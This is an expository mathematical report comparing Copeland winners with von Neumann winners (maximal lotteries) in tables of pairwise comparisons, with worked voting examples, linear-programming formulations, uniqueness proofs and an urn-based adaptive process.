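# Copeland winners and von Neumann winners: how closely two ways of choosing from pairwise comparisons agree

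## Pairwise comparisons, cycles and the two kinds of winner

A pairwise comparison records which of two options wins. Voters can choose between candidates this way, and round-robin sports competitions work the same way. A search engine can also show a user a mixture of two rankings of documents and see which ranking the user favours. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses this as its main example. Once every pair has been compared, choosing is easy if one option beats all the others, but sometimes none does. The Copeland winner is then the option that beats the largest number of others. The von Neumann winner, which economists call a maximal lottery, is a random draw among the options, with probabilities set so that no single option beats the draw on average.

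### How consistent voters produce a cycle

Three voters rank three options, a, b and c. The first voter ranks them a, b, c. The second ranks them b, c, a. The third ranks them c, a, b. The first and third voters prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. So, by majority, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. This cycle arises even though each voter's own ranking is consistent, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

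Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, trace this observation to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. They add that one person's preferences can also form a cycle. In their example, Bob prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because each time the better meal is worth a slightly longer wait. But he chooses fast food over the fancy restaurant, because the wait for the restaurant is too long.

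A table called the comparison matrix holds all such results. For K options it has K rows and K columns, and the entry in row a and column b is

P(a,b) = 2 × (probability that a beats b) − 1.

The entry is +1 if a always wins, −1 if it always loses and 0 if the two are evenly matched. In an election the probability is the share of voters who prefer a to b, so P(a,b) is that share minus the share who prefer b to a. Option a "beats" b when P(a,b) is above zero. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, P(b,a) = −P(a,b), and the diagonal is all zeros. (Some papers print the probabilities themselves, with one half as the mark of a tie. The information is the same.) The three voters above give this matrix:

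| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| c | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The size of an entry is its margin, which measures how decisively one option beats another. Replacing every win with +1 and every loss with −1 gives the sign matrix, which omits the margins. If no pair ties, the sign matrix describes what mathematicians call a tournament, a set of options with a winner for every pair.

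Any tournament can arise from majority votes among voters who each rank all the candidates. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein give McGarvey's 1953 proof of this in *Tournament Solutions*. The proof adds two voters for each pair in which a should beat b. One ranks a first, b second and the remaining candidates in some order. The other ranks the remaining candidates first, in the reverse order, then a, then b. Both voters prefer a to b, and they cancel each other out on every other pair, so K(K − 1) voters are enough for K candidates. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000), in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*, cite a similar theorem by Debord for margins: some electorate produces any given table of vote differences, provided the entries off the diagonal are all odd or all even. A strange-looking table that meets this condition is therefore possible, though it may be improbable.

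### Counting wins

Condorcet thought that an option that beats every other option should win the election. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, and the cycle above has none.

An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats, which is the number of positive entries in its row of the matrix. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018) also use a normalised score in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, dividing the count by K − 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1. A Copeland winner is any option with the highest score, and there may be several. An option's Copeland loss is the number of options that beat it. Without ties, an option's score and loss add up to K − 1, so the options with the highest score are also those with the lowest loss.

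An option's loss is also the number of results one would have to reverse to make it a Condorcet winner. Copeland winners are therefore the options that need the fewest reversals, as Brandt and colleagues point out in a footnote. A narrow defeat and a crushing one each count as one reversal, which becomes important later in this report.

Ties can be scored in several ways. Dudík and colleagues list three sensible scores: wins only, wins plus ties, and wins minus losses. Faliszewski and colleagues fit them into one family, in which a win earns one point and a tie earns α points, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. Wins only is α = 0, and wins plus ties is α = 1. Wins minus losses gives the same order as α = 1/2, the most common version of Copeland's rule, because it equals twice the α = 1/2 score minus (K − 1), the total number of wins, ties and losses.

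The value given to a tie can change the winner. In a field of five, suppose one option has two wins and two losses while another has one win and three ties. The first scores 2 whatever a tie is worth. The second scores 1, 2.5 or 4, depending on whether a tie is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Zoghi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no two options tie exactly, arguing that two complex, heavily engineered ranking systems are unlikely to be indistinguishable. The same assumption applies below except where ties are explicitly mentioned.

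The method is much older than its name. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic and philosopher born in 1232, wanted a sound way to elect abbesses and bishops. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, print his instructions from a text they date to between 1274 and 1283. There are sixteen electors, who are also the candidates, so there are 120 pairs to compare. For each pair, the two people leave the hall, the others vote, and somebody puts a dot beside the winner's letter, or beside both letters if the votes are equal. The person with the most dots takes the office. In modern terms, this is α = 1. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that the election would have lasted between 10 and 20 hours, which may be why Llull later simplified it. According to Drton, Hägele and colleagues (2001), in *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings*, two of his three surviving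 texts count pairwise victories. The third, from 1299, uses a different rule, in which the loser of each comparison drops out. Copeland made his proposal in 1951, and hardly anyone connected it with Llull for the next half century.

### Drawing at random

Copeland's rule selects a single best option, even if that option doesn't beat all the others. One can instead require that no option beat the choice, and allow the choice to be a random mix of options.

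Let w(a) be the probability of drawing option a, so that the numbers w(a) are never negative and sum to 1. The distribution w is a von Neumann winner if, for every option b,

Σₐ w(a) P(a,b) ≥ 0.

The sum is the average result of a random draw from w against b. The draw beats every option b at least half the time. It therefore also beats any other random draw at least half the time, since the result against a random draw is an average of the results against each b. The options with w(a) above zero form the support of w, and the probability on an option or a group of options is its von Neumann mass.

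To prove that such a w always exists, we can treat the comparison matrix as a game. Two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. If the first names a and the second names b, the second pays the first P(a,b), which may be negative. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and it is symmetric because P(b,a) = −P(a,b) puts both players in the same position.

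Suppose first that the players may not randomise. In the three-option cycle, a player who has to commit openly to one option loses 1/3, whichever option it is, because the opponent then names the one that beats it. If the opponent has to commit first, the same player gains 1/3.

Some distribution always meets the condition above, even when no single option does. Let v be the largest average gain that the first player can guarantee by choosing a distribution before the second player does. The second player faces the same table and can also guarantee v, but no more, so the smallest average gain to which the second player can hold the first by choosing a distribution first is −v. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, this smallest gain also equals v. Hence v = −v, so v is zero, and the first player has a distribution that yields at least zero on average against every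 b. The argument uses only the antisymmetry of the matrix, so it covers cycles of every shape.

Finding w is also practical, because the condition is a list of K linear inequalities, one for each b, and linear programming solves such lists efficiently. This takes more computation than counting plus signs along a row.

In the even cycle, each of a, b and c beats one option and loses to one, so each has a Copeland score of 1 and a normalised score of 1/2, and all three are Copeland winners. The inequalities for the von Neumann winner can be simplified by dividing by the common margin of 1/3. Against b, option a wins and c loses, so w(a) − w(c) must be at least 0. Against c the condition is w(b) ≥ w(a), and against a it is w(c) ≥ w(b). Together these give w(a) ≥ w(c) ≥ w(b) ≥ w(a), so all three are equal and the only von Neumann winner draws each option with probability 1/3. MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors*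 gives the same unique solution for that game. Unequal margins would make the three probabilities unequal.

Both methods select the same three options here, but they return different kinds of result. Copeland's rule returns a set of tied winners and doesn't specify how to choose among them. The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over the three options. Its guarantee applies to the random draw but not to the option drawn, so if a is drawn, two out of three voters still prefer c.

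When a Condorcet winner exists, both rules choose it. It alone has the highest possible Copeland score, K − 1, and Dudík and colleagues note that it is also the unique von Neumann winner, with probability 1. When there is no Condorcet winner, ties can leave several von Neumann winners. If there are only two options and they tie, for example, every mixture of them satisfies the condition, so "the support" is not uniquely defined. De Donder and colleagues cite a theorem that the von Neumann winner is unique whenever all the entries off the diagonal are odd integers, as the vote differences are in an election with an odd number of voters and no indifference. For tables with several solutions, they mention the convention of taking the largest support. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that such tables are rare in the sense that an arbitrarily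 small change in the voters' preferences can always restore a single solution.

### Margins or signs

The von Neumann winner has a margin version, computed from the comparison matrix, and a sign version, computed from the sign matrix. De Donder and colleagues call the underlying games the plurality game and the tournament game, respectively. In the sign version, for every option b, the options that beat b must have at least as much total probability as the options that lose to b. The margin version weights each win and loss by its size.

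The two agree when all margins are equal, as in the even cycle, and when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise they can differ completely. De Donder and colleagues reproduce a six-option table, originally from Laffond and co-authors, whose entries are differences in numbers of votes:

| | a | b | c | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
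| c | 1 | −1 | 0 | −9 | 1 | 1 |
| x | −1 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| y | 9 | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| z | −1 | 9 | −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

(Dividing every entry by the number of voters would bring the table into the range from −1 to +1, and would leave both versions of the winner unchanged.)

Judged by signs alone, a, b and c form a cycle, and each of x, y and z loses to two of them and beats the third. The sign version therefore gives a, b and c probability one third each. They are also the Copeland winners, with three wins each, while x, y and z have two each.

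The margin version also takes into account the size of each win. Each of a, b and c wins three comparisons by a single vote and has one defeat by nine. Choosing x, y or z with equal probability gives margins of −1, +9 and −1 against a, an average of 7/3, and the same average against b and c. x, y and z beat one another in a cycle with equal margins of 5, so the average margin against each of them is zero. The margin version therefore gives all its probability to x, y and z. The sign version gives them none, and none of them is a Copeland winner.

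The Copeland score depends only on the signs of the pairwise margins. If the Copeland winner differs from the sign version of the von Neumann winner, the two rules have used the same information differently, whereas a difference from the margin version may arise only because the margins carry information that the score leaves out. A theorem or measurement about one version does not apply to the other without a separate argument.

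The literature has not always kept them apart, partly because many people developed the idea independently. Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965. Fishburn (1984) studied them in detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, as lotteries that are "socially as preferred as every other lottery". Laslier, Laffond and Le Breton (1993) used game theory in *The bipartisan set of a tournament game* and named the support of the sign version the bipartisan set. The mathematicians Fisher and Ryan independently arrived at the tournament game in 1995. Dudík and colleagues later introduced the name "von Neumann winner" while working on dueling bandits, the problem of learning which option is best from repeated noisy comparisons.

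Brandl and colleagues list in a footnote who used which version. Kreweras, Laffond and colleagues, and Fisher and Ryan used only the signs of the margins. Fishburn allowed any odd function of the margins, which covers both versions. Brandl and colleagues use the margins, as do Dudík and colleagues.

In a tournament, the sign version is always unique, and *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) proves that its support always has an odd number of options. Brandl and colleagues prove that only the margin version satisfies both of two requirements. The first is that if two separate electorates would both accept a lottery, their union must accept it too. The second concerns near-copies, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding near-copies of an option must not change the other options' probabilities, and the option and its near-copies must divide their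 total probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only options.

### Four meanings of agreement

A set of winners and a probability distribution cannot be equal, so a claim that the two rules "agree" needs spelling out. Four versions of the claim are in play:

- Some-winner agreement: the support contains at least one Copeland winner.
- All-winners agreement: the support contains every Copeland winner.
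- Low-loss agreement: every option in the support has a low Copeland loss.
- Mass agreement: options with high Copeland scores hold most of the von Neumann mass.

The third and fourth need a threshold for "low" and "high", and much depends on where one sets it.

Two small tournaments from Brandt and colleagues help to tell the four apart. In the first, which has four options, a beats b and c; b beats c and d; c beats d; and d beats a. In the second, which has five, a beats b, c and e; b beats c and d; c beats d and e; d beats a and e; and e beats only b. In both tournaments, the sign version gives a, b and d a probability of one third each.

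An option can tie for the most wins and still get no probability in the sign version. In a six-option tournament constructed to show this, p beats q, s and t; q beats r, s and u; r beats p, t and u; s beats r, t and u; t beats q and u; and u beats p. Options p, q, r and s have three wins each, but s loses to both p and q, and the sign version spreads its probability evenly over p, q and r.

| Table and version | Copeland winners | Support | Highest loss in the support (lowest loss in the table) | Mass on Copeland winners |
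|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even cycle, both versions | a, b, c | a, b, c | 1 (1) | 1 |
| Four options, sign | a, b | a, b, d | 2 (1) | 2/3 |
| Five options, sign | a | a, b, d | 2 (1) | 1/3 |
| Six options p to u, sign | p, q, r, s | p, q, r | 2 (2) | 1 |
| De Donder table, sign | a, b, c | a, b, c | 2 (2) | 1 |
| De Donder table, margin | a, b, c | x, y, z | 3 (2) | 0 |

All-winners agreement implies some-winner agreement, since there is always at least one Copeland winner. The converse fails in the tournament on p to u, where s is left out. Low-loss agreement implies mass agreement at the same threshold. For example, if every supported option has a loss of at most two, then the options with a loss of at most two hold all the mass. The converse also fails, as in the four-option case, where the Copeland winners hold two thirds of the mass and the remaining third is on d, whose loss is as high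 as any in the table.

The links between the first pair and the second pair are weaker. If "low loss" means the lowest loss in the table, then every supported option is a Copeland winner, so some-winner agreement follows. Likewise, mass agreement follows if "high score" means the highest score. Neither implication holds if the threshold is relaxed by even one loss. In the margin version of the De Donder table, every supported option has only one more loss than the best option, but none is a Copeland winner.

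The support can include every Copeland winner without giving them most of the probability. In the five-option tournament, the only Copeland winner is in the support but has just a third of the probability. Option c has none, although it has as many wins as b and d. Brandt and colleagues warn that the probabilities need not reflect how strong the options are, and that a rule which chose the most probable option could drop a winner after its results had improved.

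When a table has a Condorcet winner, all four kinds of agreement hold automatically, with a loss of zero and a mass of 1. A percentage taken over every table in a data set therefore includes any tables with a Condorcet winner, where the two rules could not differ. Dudík and colleagues report figures for the first three kinds of agreement on search-ranking data, and how impressive those figures are depends partly on how many of the tables had a Condorcet winner.

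## How the von Neumann winner sets its weights

An option's Copeland score can be counted from its row of the comparison matrix alone. Its weight w(a) in the von Neumann winner depends on the other options' weights, which in turn depend on it, so one has to solve for all K weights together.

### The linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the K weights and one extra number, v:

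maximise v

subject to Σₐ w(a) P(a,b) ≥ v for every option b,

Σₐ w(a) = 1, and w(a) ≥ 0 for every option a.

The first constraint keeps v at or below the draw's worst average result against any option, so the solution is the distribution whose worst result is as good as possible. The minimax argument in the previous section shows that the best v is zero, so one can fix v = 0 in advance and look for any w that meets the constraints. *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games*, a reference post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a distribution is optimal exactly when its worst average result is zero, so checking a proposed answer takes K sums.

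If several distributions qualify, this program may return any of them. *Computing the Minimal Covering Set* (Brandt and Fischer, 2008) fixes v at zero, adds the constraint w(b) + Σₐ w(a) P(a,b) ≥ ε for every b, and maximises ε instead. The maximum ε is above zero, so every option either has some weight or strictly loses to the draw, and the solution has the largest possible support. *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (Rivest and Shen, 2010) selects the most even solution, measured by the smallest sum of squared weights.

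Brandt and Fischer also prove that deciding whether an option belongs to the largest support is P-complete, even if every entry is +1, 0 or −1. The problem is therefore among the hardest that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Complexity theorists would be very surprised if there were a general method as simple as counting wins.

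### Exact ties and zero weights

Let r(b) = Σₐ w(a) P(a,b), the draw's average result against b. No r(b) is negative. Now suppose that the opponent also comes from a random draw with the weights w. The average result is then Σ_b w(b) r(b), and it must be zero because the two sides are identical. A sum of terms that are never negative can only be zero if each term is zero, so

w(b) r(b) = 0 for every option b.

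An option with positive weight therefore ties exactly with the draw, and an option that would lose to the draw gets no weight.

*The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) gives a tournament of 36 options in which this is easy to check. The sign version gives nine options a weight of 1/9 each. Each of the nine beats four of the other eight and loses to four, so it ties with the draw. Each of the other 27 options beats four of the nine and loses to five, so it loses to the draw by 1/9.

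The same tournament shows that the two rules count wins differently. The nine options with weight each have a Copeland score of 19, and the others each have 17. Copeland's rule gives a point for every win, whichever option lost. But 15 of the 19 wins are over options with no weight, so they add nothing to an option's result against the von Neumann winner's random draw. The same is true of 13 of the 17 wins of each option outside the support. Only results against the nine affect that result, and each option without weight loses to one more of the nine than each option with weight does.

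A win over an option with no weight can still matter by keeping that option out. In the four-option tournament of the previous section, a, b and d each have weight 1/3 and c has none. If c beat a instead of losing to it, c would beat both a and d. It would then beat the draw by 1/3, so the old weights would no longer work. The new solution gives 1/3 each to a, b and c. Option d loses all its weight even though none of its results changed, and a keeps its 1/3 despite losing a Copeland point.

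### A cycle with unequal margins

Suppose that a beats b by x, b beats c by y, and c beats a by z, with all three margins above zero. The draw must not lose to any of them:

- against a: z·w(c) ≥ x·w(b)
- against b: x·w(a) ≥ y·w(c)
- against c: y·w(b) ≥ z·w(a)

As in the even cycle, the inequalities run in a circle, which forces all three to be equalities. Hence

w(a) : w(b) : w(c) = y : z : x.

Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

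In an example with 20 voters, nine rank the options a, b, c, another nine rank them c, a, b, and two rank them b, c, a. Option a beats b by 18 votes to 2, while b beats c and c beats a, each by 11 to 9. So x = 0.8 and y = z = 0.1.

| Option | Beats | Votes in its two comparisons, out of 40 | Copeland score | Weight, sign version | Weight, margin version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, 18–2 | 27 | 1 | 1/3 | 10% |
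| b | c, 11–9 | 13 | 1 | 1/3 | 10% |
| c | a, 11–9 | 20 | 1 | 1/3 | 80% |

Option c gets 80% because a's win over b is so large, even though all three Copeland scores are equal and c doesn't have the most votes. To tie with a, the draw has to offset b's loss of 0.8 to a with c's win of 0.1 over a, which takes eight times as much weight on c as on b. To tie with b, it has to offset a's win of 0.8 over b with c's loss of 0.1 to b, which takes eight times as much weight on c as on a.

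These weights don't measure how good each item is. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) includes a method that ranks items by their weight in the maximal lottery. In this example, that method would tie a with b, although 18 of the 20 voters prefer a to b.

How unequal the weights are depends on how much large margins count. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, give an example with five voters in which *a* beats *b* by one vote, *b* beats *c* by three, and *c* beats *a* by one. The weight of *a* is 1/3 in the sign version and 3/5 in the margin version. They also give its weight as τ(3)/(τ(3) + 2) for any of the odd functions τ that Fishburn allowed, scaled so that τ(1) = 1. Cubing the margins, for example, would raise it to 27/29, or about 93%. The Copeland scores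 of *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, whichever function is used.

Under this formula, an option also loses weight when its winning margin grows. The weight of c is x/(x + y + z), and c's winning margin, z, appears only in the denominator. If c beat a by 0.3 instead of 0.1, with x and y unchanged, its weight would fall from 80% to 67%, while the weight of b, the option that beats c, would rise from 10% to 25%. Rivest and Shen use the three-option cycle to show that their voting method, the margin version, is not monotonic, meaning that a candidate's chances can fall when a voter moves it up the ballot.

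The same effect appears in ecological models of three species that replace one another in a cycle. In *Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Models with Inhomogeneous Reaction Rates* (2010), the populations at which all three species coexist follow the formula above, with replacement rates in place of margins. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) notes that making a species less dominant raises its share of the population at this coexistence point, and calls a related result about extinction "survival of the weakest".

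### When there is only one solution

Tournaments and odd-integer tables, discussed in the previous section, have a single solution. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) shows that tables whose margins are drawn at random from a continuous distribution also have a single solution, with probability 1. Real vote counts are whole numbers, so exact ties do occur. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, and only about 77% had a unique solution. With 101 voters, all of them would have had one, because every vote difference would have been odd.

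*Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) gives a four-option example of how a tie affects the weights, rescaled here to fit the comparison matrix. Options a and b tie, and so do c and d. Option c beats a by 0.1 and loses to b by 0.2, while d loses to a by 0.2 and beats b by 0.1. Any mixture of a and b that gives each of them between one third and two thirds is a von Neumann winner. If a instead beats b by 0.01, the only von Neumann winner puts about 64.5% on a, 32.3% on b and 3.2% on c. However small a's lead is, a gets exactly twice the weight of b, and c gets a little weight.

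The support has gone from two options to three, and a unique solution always has an odd number of supported options. The sign version has a short proof. If we keep only the rows and columns of the supported options, the weights solve a system of equations whose right-hand sides are all zero, because the draw ties with each of these options. Such a system has a solution other than all zeros only if its matrix has determinant zero. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that P(b,a) = −P(a,b). *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) proves that a skew-symmetric matrix of even size, with odd numbers everywhere off the diagonal, has the square of an odd number as its determinant. That square is never zero, so the number of supported options can't be even.

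For example, rock-paper-scissors can be played with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. The von Neumann winner then gives paper, scissors and the well a weight of one third each, and rock a weight of zero.

For margins of any size, Brandl starts from the fact that a skew-symmetric matrix G of odd size n is always singular. Transposing a matrix leaves its determinant unchanged, and here the transpose is −G, so

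det(G) = det(−G) = (−1)ⁿ det(G) = −det(G),

which is only possible if det(G) = 0.

Suppose that w is the only solution and has an even number of supported options. Set aside one of them, i. An odd number remain, so their matrix is singular, and some non-zero adjustment u to their weights leaves the draw's result against each of them unchanged. Choose the sign of u so that adding it doesn't improve i's result against the draw. Adding a small enough positive multiple of u to w keeps all the weights non-negative, and the draw still doesn't lose to any supported option.

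Brandl shows that when the solution is unique, no option outside the support ties with the draw. Each one loses to the draw by some margin, and so still loses after a small enough adjustment to the weights. Rescaling the adjusted weights to sum to 1 therefore gives a second solution, which differs from w because u leaves i's weight unchanged while changing others. This contradicts uniqueness, so the support must contain an odd number of options.

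### An urn that approaches the weights

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a way to approach the von Neumann winner without solving equations. The process starts with an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, relabels the one with the option she likes less to match the other, and puts both back. With a small probability r, called the mutation rate, the round instead consists of drawing one ball and giving it a random label, so that no option disappears for good.

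They prove that, if r is small enough and the urn is large enough for that r, the mix of labels is close to a von Neumann winner in all but a small fraction of rounds. This holds for any starting mix. The options that win the rounds also occur in nearly the same proportions.

To see why, let p(i) be the share of balls labelled i, and m(i) the average margin of i against a ball drawn from the urn. In one round, the number of balls labelled i changes on average by

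2(1 − r) p(i) m(i) + r(1/K − p(i)).

Apart from the small mutation term, an option gains balls when it beats the current mix and loses them when the mix beats it. The mix can stay constant only when every option with a substantial share ties with the mix, which is the equilibrium condition derived above.

In the 20-voter cycle, suppose the urn starts with equal shares of a, b and c. Balls labelled b quickly turn into a, because a beats b by 0.8. At first c's share doesn't change, because c beats a by the same margin as it loses to b. Once a outnumbers b, c meets a more often than b, so its share grows. It stops growing when a and b are level again, and a and b are both steady only when c is eight times as common as either.

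Without mutations, the shares in a very large urn would circle around this point instead of settling there, and a finite urn would end up with a single label. If mutations are too rare for the size of the urn, it will also have only one label most of the time.

The process can be quick when there is a Condorcet winner. In a simulation with 900 voters and 50 balls, at least 90% of the balls carried the Condorcet winner's label in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards, and only 160 voters had taken part by round 177. In another of Brandl and Brandt's examples, three options form a cycle with margins of 1/3, 2/9 and 1/9, and all of them beat a fourth by 1/3. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0, and the first three are the same as the cycle formula gives without the fourth option. Beating the fourth option raises each of the other Copeland scores from 1 to 2, but in the urn these wins become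 rare as the fourth option's balls disappear.

Two variants bring the urn closer to Copeland's rule. If all the voters decide each round by majority, the urn approaches the sign version. If instead one voter decides each round, the labels start in equal numbers and nobody relabels any balls, each option wins rounds in proportion to its Borda score, its total votes across all its comparisons. Combining the two variants gives an urn that differs from the majority urn only in that losing balls keep their labels, so the options' shares stay equal. If the first ball goes back before the second draw, an option with Copeland score s wins a fraction (2s + 1)/K² of this combined urn's rounds, so the Copeland winners win most often.

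## Why high Copeland scores and von Neumann mass tend to go together

Copeland scores and von Neumann weights come from the same wins and losses, and a few short inequalities limit how far apart they can drift. Most of these inequalities hold only for the sign version. A five-option table from De Donder and colleagues, whose entries are differences in numbers of votes, is handy for checking them:

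| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| c | 5 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| e | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Options c and d are the Copeland winners with three wins each, while a and b have two and e has none. Since b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, all by 3 votes, an even draw among b, c and d ties with each of them. The draw also beats a and e, whether or not margins are counted, so both versions of the von Neumann winner give b, c and d a weight of one third each.

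### Options that neither rule can choose

Both rules pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. More generally, both pick only from the top cycle, which is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. In the table above, the top cycle consists of a, b, c and d. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option.

Every Copeland winner is in the top cycle. If the top cycle has t members, each of them beats all K − t outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the K − t − 1 other outsiders. Every member therefore has a higher score than every outsider, as Brandt and colleagues note.

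A von Neumann winner gives positive probability only to options in the top cycle. To see why, let u be a von Neumann winner of the smaller table that contains only the top cycle. In the full table, u still loses to no member of the top cycle, and it beats every outsider because all its options do. So u is also a von Neumann winner of the full table. Now suppose another von Neumann winner, w, gave outsiders a positive probability. Against u, each member drawn from w would at best tie on average, and each outsider would lose. So w would lose to u, which is impossible because a von Neumann winner never loses to another draw.

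This argument doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so it covers both versions. De Donder and colleagues use a different argument to reach the same result for margins that are odd integers. Some well-known rules lack this property. The Kramer–Simpson rule, for example, picks the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. In the table above it picks e, which loses all four of its comparisons, but each by only one vote.

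In the sign version, both rules also choose only from a smaller group, the uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. In the table, d covers a because d beats a, b and e, while a beats only b and e. The uncovered set is b, c and d.

A Copeland winner is always uncovered, since an option that covered it would have at least one more win. The sign version of the von Neumann winner also gives weight only to uncovered options. Suppose instead that a covers b and b has some weight. Then b ties with the draw. Option a does at least as well as b against every option in the draw, and strictly better against b, since a beats b and b only ties with itself. So a would beat the draw, which no option can do.

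Brandt and colleagues give an equivalent description of the uncovered set: an option belongs to it exactly when, for every other option, it beats either that option or something that beats that option. Copeland winners and the options in the sign version's support all have this property.

With margins, the second half of the proof fails, because b may win by more than a does against the same opponent. In the six-option table at the start of this report, the margin version puts all its weight on x, y and z, although other options cover all three. De Donder and colleagues therefore define a weighted kind of covering, in which a must beat b and have at least as good a margin as b against every other option. The options that nothing covers in this stricter sense include all the Copeland winners, the whole support of the margin version and the Borda winners, which have the most votes in total.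 This set can be broad, though. In the five-option table it includes b, c, d and even e, which stays in because its defeats are narrow.

These results are more informative for some tables than for others. If the uncovered set has three members out of a hundred, both rules must choose from the same three options, but if every option is uncovered, the results rule nothing out. Brandt and colleagues describe a set smaller than the uncovered set, the minimal covering set, which always contains the sign version's support but sometimes contains no Copeland winner.

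### The average score under the von Neumann winner

Containment only rules options out. To say something about scores, one can add up the conditions that define the von Neumann winner.

Let s(a) be the Copeland score of a. Its row in the sign matrix adds up to its wins minus its losses, which is 2s(a) − (K − 1). As before, r(b) is the average result of the draw against b, and it is never negative. Adding up r(b) over all K options gives

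Σ_b r(b) = Σₐ w(a) [2s(a) − (K − 1)] = 2 Σₐ w(a) s(a) − (K − 1) ≥ 0,

and therefore, in the sign version,

Σₐ w(a) s(a) ≥ (K − 1)/2.

The left-hand side is the expected Copeland score of an option drawn from the von Neumann winner. The right-hand side is the average of all K scores, since each of the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons produces one win. An option drawn with the von Neumann weights is therefore expected to win at least as many comparisons as one drawn uniformly at random, so weight and Copeland score can't be negatively correlated across the options of a tournament.

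Any positive correlation comes from the options outside the support. Supported options tie with the draw, so their r(b) is zero, and the expected score exceeds the plain average by half the sum of r(b) over the other options. In the five-option table, the draw beats a by 1/3 and e by 1 when only signs count. Half of their sum is 2/3, so the expected score is 2 + 2/3, which matches (2 + 3 + 3)/3. In the 36-option tournament of the previous section, each of the 27 options outside the support loses to the draw by 1/9. The expected score is therefore 1.5 above the average of 17.5, or 19, which is the score of each of the nine supported options.

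If every option has some weight, the sum of r(b) is zero, and so is the correlation. One of the tournaments in Brandt and colleagues has five options, p, q, x, y and z. Option p beats x, y and z, which form a cycle. All three of them beat q, and q beats p. The sign version gives p and q one third each and x, y and z one ninth each. Option p has three wins, x, y and z have two each, and q has one, so q has the lowest score but three times the weight of x. The expected score under these weights is 2, the same as the unweighted average.

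The same calculation, restricted to the supported options, shows that an option's weight is never correlated with its number of wins against the other supported options. High scores and high weights therefore go together mainly because the sign version gives no weight to options that lose to the draw.

An expected score of half the maximum is also a fairly weak guarantee that the mass lies on high-scoring options. Let f be the fraction of the mass on options that beat at least a quarter of their opponents. The rest of the mass is on options with normalised scores below 1/4, so the expected normalised score is at most f + (1 − f)/4. It must be at least 1/2, so f is at least 1/3. For a threshold of one half, the same reasoning shows only that some option with positive mass reaches it.

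In the margin version, the row of a in the comparison matrix adds up to something else. Let B(a) be the sum of a's probabilities of winning its K − 1 comparisons. This is its Borda score, divided by the number of voters if the table comes from an election. The row sum is 2B(a) − (K − 1), so the argument above gives

Σₐ w(a) B(a) ≥ (K − 1)/2.

With margins, then, the Borda score, rather than the Copeland score, can't be negatively correlated with weight. This fits a footnote in which De Donder and colleagues describe the Borda rule as in some sense the margin counterpart of Copeland's rule. The 20-voter cycle in the previous section has vote totals of 27, 13 and 20 and weights of 10%, 10% and 80%. The weighted average of the totals is 2.7 + 1.3 + 16 = 20, which equals the plain average, as it must when every option has weight.

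The inequality for Copeland scores can fail in the margin version. In the six-option table, all the weight is on x, y and z, which have two wins each, below the average of 2.5. Their Borda scores, however, are above average, since their rows each add up to +7 and those of a, b and c each add up to −7.

### A Copeland winner and its conquerors

Call the options that beat a its conquerors. In the sign version, they hold at least as much mass as the options that a beats. If the conquerors hold L(a), the options that a beats hold 1 − w(a) − L(a). Hence

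L(a) ≥ (1 − w(a))/2.

If a has any weight, it ties on average with a candidate drawn from w, so the candidates that beat a hold as much mass as those it beats. Whether or not a has weight, the candidates that beat it hold at least (1 − w(a))/2 of the mass. Together with a, they hold at least (1 + w(a))/2, which is never less than half.

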